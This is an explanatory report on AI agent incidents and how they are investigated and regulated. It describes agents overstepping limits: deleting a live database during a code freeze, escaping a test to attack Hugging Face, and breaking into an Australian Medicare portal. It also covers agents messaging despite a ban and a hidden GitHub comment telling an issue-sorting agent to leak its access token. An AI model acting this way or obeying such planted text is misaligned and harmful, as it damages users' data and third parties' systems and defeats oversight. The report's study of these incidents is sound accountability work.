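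Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for one, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead of the board, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. Making the board visible was therefore enough to start the agents communicating. No agent shared a key, because the agents that held the keys never opened the board.

In a separate run where agents were forbidden to message other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack, so it doesn't show how much difference the ban made.

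The experiment doesn't test why agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The escape depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline test couldn't reproduce.

### Are prompt injections rare or rarely detected?

Of the 199 incidents in the catalogue behind ROGUE-AI that qualified for rebuilding, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of these involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a high-impact step without the check that a human process would require (21). Only 2 of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 qualifying incidents that researchers demonstrated on commercial products.

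AI models assigned these labels, and an author checked a sample. When another model labelled the 72 real harms without seeing the earlier answers, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disputed cases involved an attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), lists 184 events with real harm, of which 92 were attacks and 87 had no adversary. This balance differs from the one Wang and colleagues found, probably largely because the two catalogues differ in scope. The registry includes attacks on AI systems that took no action themselves and cases where a person acted on an AI's output, whereas Wang and colleagues count only harm from an agent's own actions. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't supply failure rates, because it contains only disclosed events and no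 count of the agents in use.

Neither catalogue can include a theft that nobody noticed, and thefts are easier to miss than deletions. As a made-up example, suppose half of all accidents are publicly reported but only one in a hundred successful injections is. The 62 reported harms without an attacker would then represent 124 real ones, and the 2 reported injections would represent 200.

Researchers can avoid some of this problem by counting planted instructions instead of victims. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that agents receive but people viewing the page can't see. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. In one, an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini command-line tool contained a hidden comment telling the agent that sorts the project's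 issues to copy its access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

The true number is higher, because the count excludes visible instructions and includes only a small sample of comments. Few of the attacked projects seem to have noticed. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online, and only one project attacked by an outsider had removed the text.

Nakibly and Babo also gave the 43 attacks to five models, with tools that recorded the requested actions without performing them. GPT-5.6-luna obeyed 8 of the attacks, and the other four models obeyed none. With the hidden text removed, no model requested the attacker's action. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the study doesn't establish whether any of the projects' real agents obeyed. The projects' run logs might show that.

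*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 12,000 planted instructions among 1.2 billion web addresses. Many were attempts by site owners to protect their content or detect bots, and models followed them at most 8% of the time. Google and the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns in their own scans, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

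These counts suggest that attacks are rare on public pages and that most current models resist the ones that exist. In the replications of 12 published injection exploits, the five main models likewise caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, although the injected text didn't always reach them. But EchoLeak used private email, which outsiders can't scan, so it is unknown how often anyone has stolen a company's data that way.

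### The Replit rebuild and the public record

The Replit rebuild shows that a test suite that uses the live database can lead an agent to delete live data. To conclude that this happened to Lemkin, an investigator would also need evidence that his project had such a test suite and that the agent ran it.

| Detail | Rebuild | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Previews, tests and the live site share one | heise online and SaaStr both describe a shared database |
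| Code freeze | The system prompt declares it | Lemkin's posts and project file |
| Task | Repair a broken search | Lemkin's exact request isn't public |
| Data before the harmful command | Intact | The agent said the database looked empty |
| Harmful command | `make test` | `npm run db:push`, according to the agent |

There is good evidence for the shared database but not for the test run. SaaStr describes "destructive commands" that the agent ran after its queries came back empty, and doesn't mention a test suite. Wang and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database for this case. One article filed there, *Report 5577* (2025), quotes the agent's admission that it "ran database commands without permission" and doesn't mention tests either. The researchers acknowledge that their replication has to reconstruct the mechanism when a report doesn't give one.

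The choice of command changes what the experiment tests. An agent that runs tests may think it is only checking its work and not see the danger. A push explicitly changes a database, which the freeze forbade. A temporary test database would have removed the danger in the rebuild, but it wouldn't have stopped a push to the live database. Separating development from production, as Replit later did, should prevent both problems during a working session.

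A test run could still have contributed to the loss, because a test setup that recreates a table would leave it empty before the push. The agent had also claimed to be running unit tests that week, but no public record connects a test to the loss.

The result of a rebuild also depends on who fills in the missing details. The researchers had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without showing it the existing versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, the two sets had similar overall rates of harm, but for 5 of the 11 incidents they disagreed on whether the harm recurred. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since each version ran only about three times, but a single rebuild is still weak evidence about an incident.

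Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could fill in the missing context in many plausible ways and run each one. For the Replit incident, the scenarios would include at least a test run, a push to a full database and a push to an already empty one. If agents found an empty database and then tried `db:push` only in the test-run scenario, that explanation would become more credible, and Replit's engineers would know to check the database log for a table recreated shortly before the push.

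## Contracts, laws and official inquiries that assign responsibility

A court, tribunal or regulator can order someone to pay or to change their conduct by applying a contract or a law to the facts of an incident. Without such a ruling, Lemkin wouldn't be entitled to anything just because Replit's engineers checked the database log and found what had emptied his tables. There have been hardly any rulings on incidents caused by AI agents so far. Replit offered a refund, Grigorev blamed himself and Amazon published a correction, all without a ruling.

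### What the vendor's terms allow

A customer who wants compensation usually has to start with the vendor's terms. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 made the user responsible for "all activities that occur under your account". A clause like this assigns responsibility without resolving the hardest problem in attribution, which is whether the person or the agent acted. The cloud host's log couldn't show whether Dana or her agent had sent the deletion, but under such a clause she would be responsible either way because the account was hers.

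The same terms limited OpenAI's total liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers also limited liability to about a year's fees and excluded indirect losses.

These limits affect whether anyone investigates. Suppose Dana's employer pays $6,000 a year for its coding agent and loses $80,000 in orders. Even if the employer proved that the agent was at fault, it could recover at most $6,000 under such a limit, which might not pay for a forensic report.

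A contract's limits on liability bind only its parties. The car rental companies that lost bookings in the PocketOS deletion were PocketOS's customers, not Cursor's or Railway's. A third party whose systems an agent enters hasn't accepted any limit, but also has no contract to sue under. In many countries, negligence claims for purely financial loss are hard to win.

Vendors often revise their terms, so an investigator should save the version that applied on the day of the incident. A business with some bargaining power may benefit more from a vendor's promise to preserve session records on request than from a higher liability limit, because it may be unable to prove any claim without those records.

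### From Moffatt v. Air Canada to California's AB 316

The best-known early ruling concerns a chatbot that only gave advice. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow refunds after travel.

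Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

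In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer won with a screenshot of the chatbot's false statement. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any because the false statement was itself the wrong. A screenshot of a confession like the one from Replit's agent would prove much less, because it would show only the agent's account of what it had done. The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts.

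A later US case concerned the software vendor instead of the company using the software. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job applicant, pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, because they had allegedly delegated hiring decisions to it. The judge decided only that the case could continue and did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated.

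Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other parties' share of the fault. An investigator therefore gains little by showing that nobody told the agent to act, and what the company knew beforehand matters more.

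According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face attack violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The computer crime law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it wouldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI's unpublished notes from 27 June, when staff let the test run continue, would be relevant, and a court could order the company to produce them.

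US regulators can demand documents too. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for records of safety incidents.

### Logging and reporting under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

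The EU has since reached a political agreement, dated 7 May 2026, to delay many of the high-risk duties, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The agreement still needed formal adoption when the guide went to press. The later dates below come from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a proposal for agent incident reports that draws on 23 experts.

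| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep logs for six months | Providers and users of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

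On paper, providers may have to start reporting incidents more than a year before they have to start keeping the logs investigators would use to explain them. The reporting duty may have little effect until then, because the postponed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

Most of the agents in the deletion cases would probably fall outside the logging rules even after 2027, since helping a programmer isn't one of the listed uses. The rules also leave much to the provider. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the delegation of tasks. They also warn that six months may be too short a time to keep logs when an attack builds up slowly. It would also have been too short for the break-in that Anthropic took about seven months to discover.

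The duty to report depends on actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A flaw with no known victims, like EchoLeak, wouldn't trigger it.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by a product a way to obtain evidence from its maker. It covers products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A vendor can't exclude or limit this liability in its terms.

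The claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

Even with that presumption, the claimant still has to show damage and a causal link, though a court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If the claimant has received the evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. A claim about a model's choice of command looks like a good candidate for this rule.

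The duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, which no longer includes a session log the vendor has already deleted under its ordinary retention policy. Courts will have to decide whether this routine deletion counts as a failure to disclose.

Few of the businesses in the earlier cases could have claimed under the directive even if it had applied at the time, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. Suppose an agent runs the same faulty command on two computers, erasing a family's photographs on one and a wedding photographer's client files on the other. The family could claim for any financial loss, such as the cost of recovering the files, but the photographer couldn't and would have to rely on the vendor's terms.

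The directive also doesn't treat a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss as damage in itself. The tenant whose bank details Noor's agent emailed to a stranger would need to rely on data protection law instead.

### Australia's inquiries into the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The incident led to a government review in September, and a parliamentary committee that had been studying AI since August also considered it. The dates below come from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

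| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health research institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
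| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has the flaw OpenAI described |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

Unlike the public dates in the Philadelphia police case, these dates show how much of the delay came after the company knew. OpenAI took at most 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before reporting the breach. He conceded that it should have told the agency much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

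Establishing what the agent took is harder. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence in its review that the agent had accessed patient records (also reported in Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*, which describes the portal's data as non-sensitive.

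This carries more weight if the government had its own evidence than if it relied on OpenAI's. The agency's tests in September showed that the flaw existed, but not what the agent had done with it in June. To establish that, investigators would need to compare the portal's server logs from June with the agent's transcript. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) describes the government's investigation as forensic, so it may include such a comparison. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, which suggests that nothing in the agency's logs had triggered an alert.

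The committee could question companies in public. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported in September that the committee had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Kwon answered for OpenAI at the October hearing. He confirmed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

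OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to Information Age, it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. An outside body without access to those records couldn't check whether the search had missed any.

In its early advice, the committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Such experts could have alerted Services Australia in August if they had had the right to contact victims without the company's consent.

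The committee's advice isn't binding. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting duty. Dedicated AI safety legislation may follow in 2027.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of the most advanced models, request access to the models and evaluate them, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* explains. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The unit responsible had only 36 people when the powers took effect.

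*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations.

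*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It hasn't found that either company broke the law.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

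A Commission official, speaking anonymously, took the opposite view. The official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny, which quotes both men's positions from the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

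The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and agents on the open internet were operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside one.

The Commission may have a stronger argument under the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, OpenAI or Anthropic would have violated the Act by preparing inadequately for the test, and the escape would be evidence of that failure.

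Whether the exemption applies may also depend on the model. The case for it is strongest for OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of Anthropic's incidents involved models that it offers to customers. If a model was already on the EU market at the time, its developer can't easily argue that the test came before release. Investigators would therefore need to establish which model took each action, and when, before they could settle the legal question.

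### A proposed incident report for agents

A regulator that can demand records still has to know which ones to ask for. Pustozerova and colleagues list the information that a report on an agent security incident should contain. They designed the list for attacks on agents, such as prompt injections, but say that the part describing the agent could also be used when the agent itself caused the harm. Several of the proposed fields would have provided information that was missing in the earlier cases.

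| Field in the report | What it records | Case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Effective tool use | Each tool call, with its details and the response | Replit: which command removed the data |
| Effective autonomy | How freely the agent was acting at the time | Kiro: whether an engineer approved the deletion |
| Data reads and writes | Everything the agent read or changed | Copilot: files missing from the audit log |
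| Delegation chain | Every person or agent that passed the task on | OpenClaw: an agent's instruction labelled "user" |
| Authentication tokens | Which credential the agent used | PocketOS: what the token was for, and where the agent found it |
| Communication logs | Messages between agents | Hugging Face: who took part in the attack |

The proposed report would have to give both an agent's theoretical and effective autonomy. This distinction is especially useful because it would stop a vendor from describing only its agent's default settings, as Amazon did with Kiro.

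It would also include the agent's messages with its user, its reasoning and the origin of any outside data. The proposal recommends preserving the full model input in a form that nobody can alter without detection.

Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that storing and processing all this is expensive, and warn that the paperwork could itself cause failures. They leave open which fields should be mandatory and how long before and after an incident the log should run.

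Privacy is a harder objection. An agent that sorts email will have other people's messages in its input, and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Full reports could also expose trade secrets, and an attacker might target a company to force it to file a report that reveals confidential information. A report that contained working access tokens would endanger anyone whose systems they open, so it should identify a token without reproducing it.

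The proposal's best answer is to separate the evidence a company keeps from the evidence it discloses. A court might see the full record, while the public version would contain only broad categories and no narrative text that could identify anyone.

This would protect privacy but remove much of what makes a report useful to other companies. In a public version of the DataTalks.Club case, the category might be "wrong target". Readers wouldn't learn about the swapped state file, the detail that would help another Terraform user avoid the same mistake.

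Judging by aviation, companies can share more than this. EU aviation rules make reporting mandatory, remove names from the reports and protect people from punishment for honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the AI Act. This protection would suit an engineer who approved the wrong command, but a company could also use it to avoid paying for the damage. It should therefore probably cover the person who reports, without limiting the company's liability to its victims.
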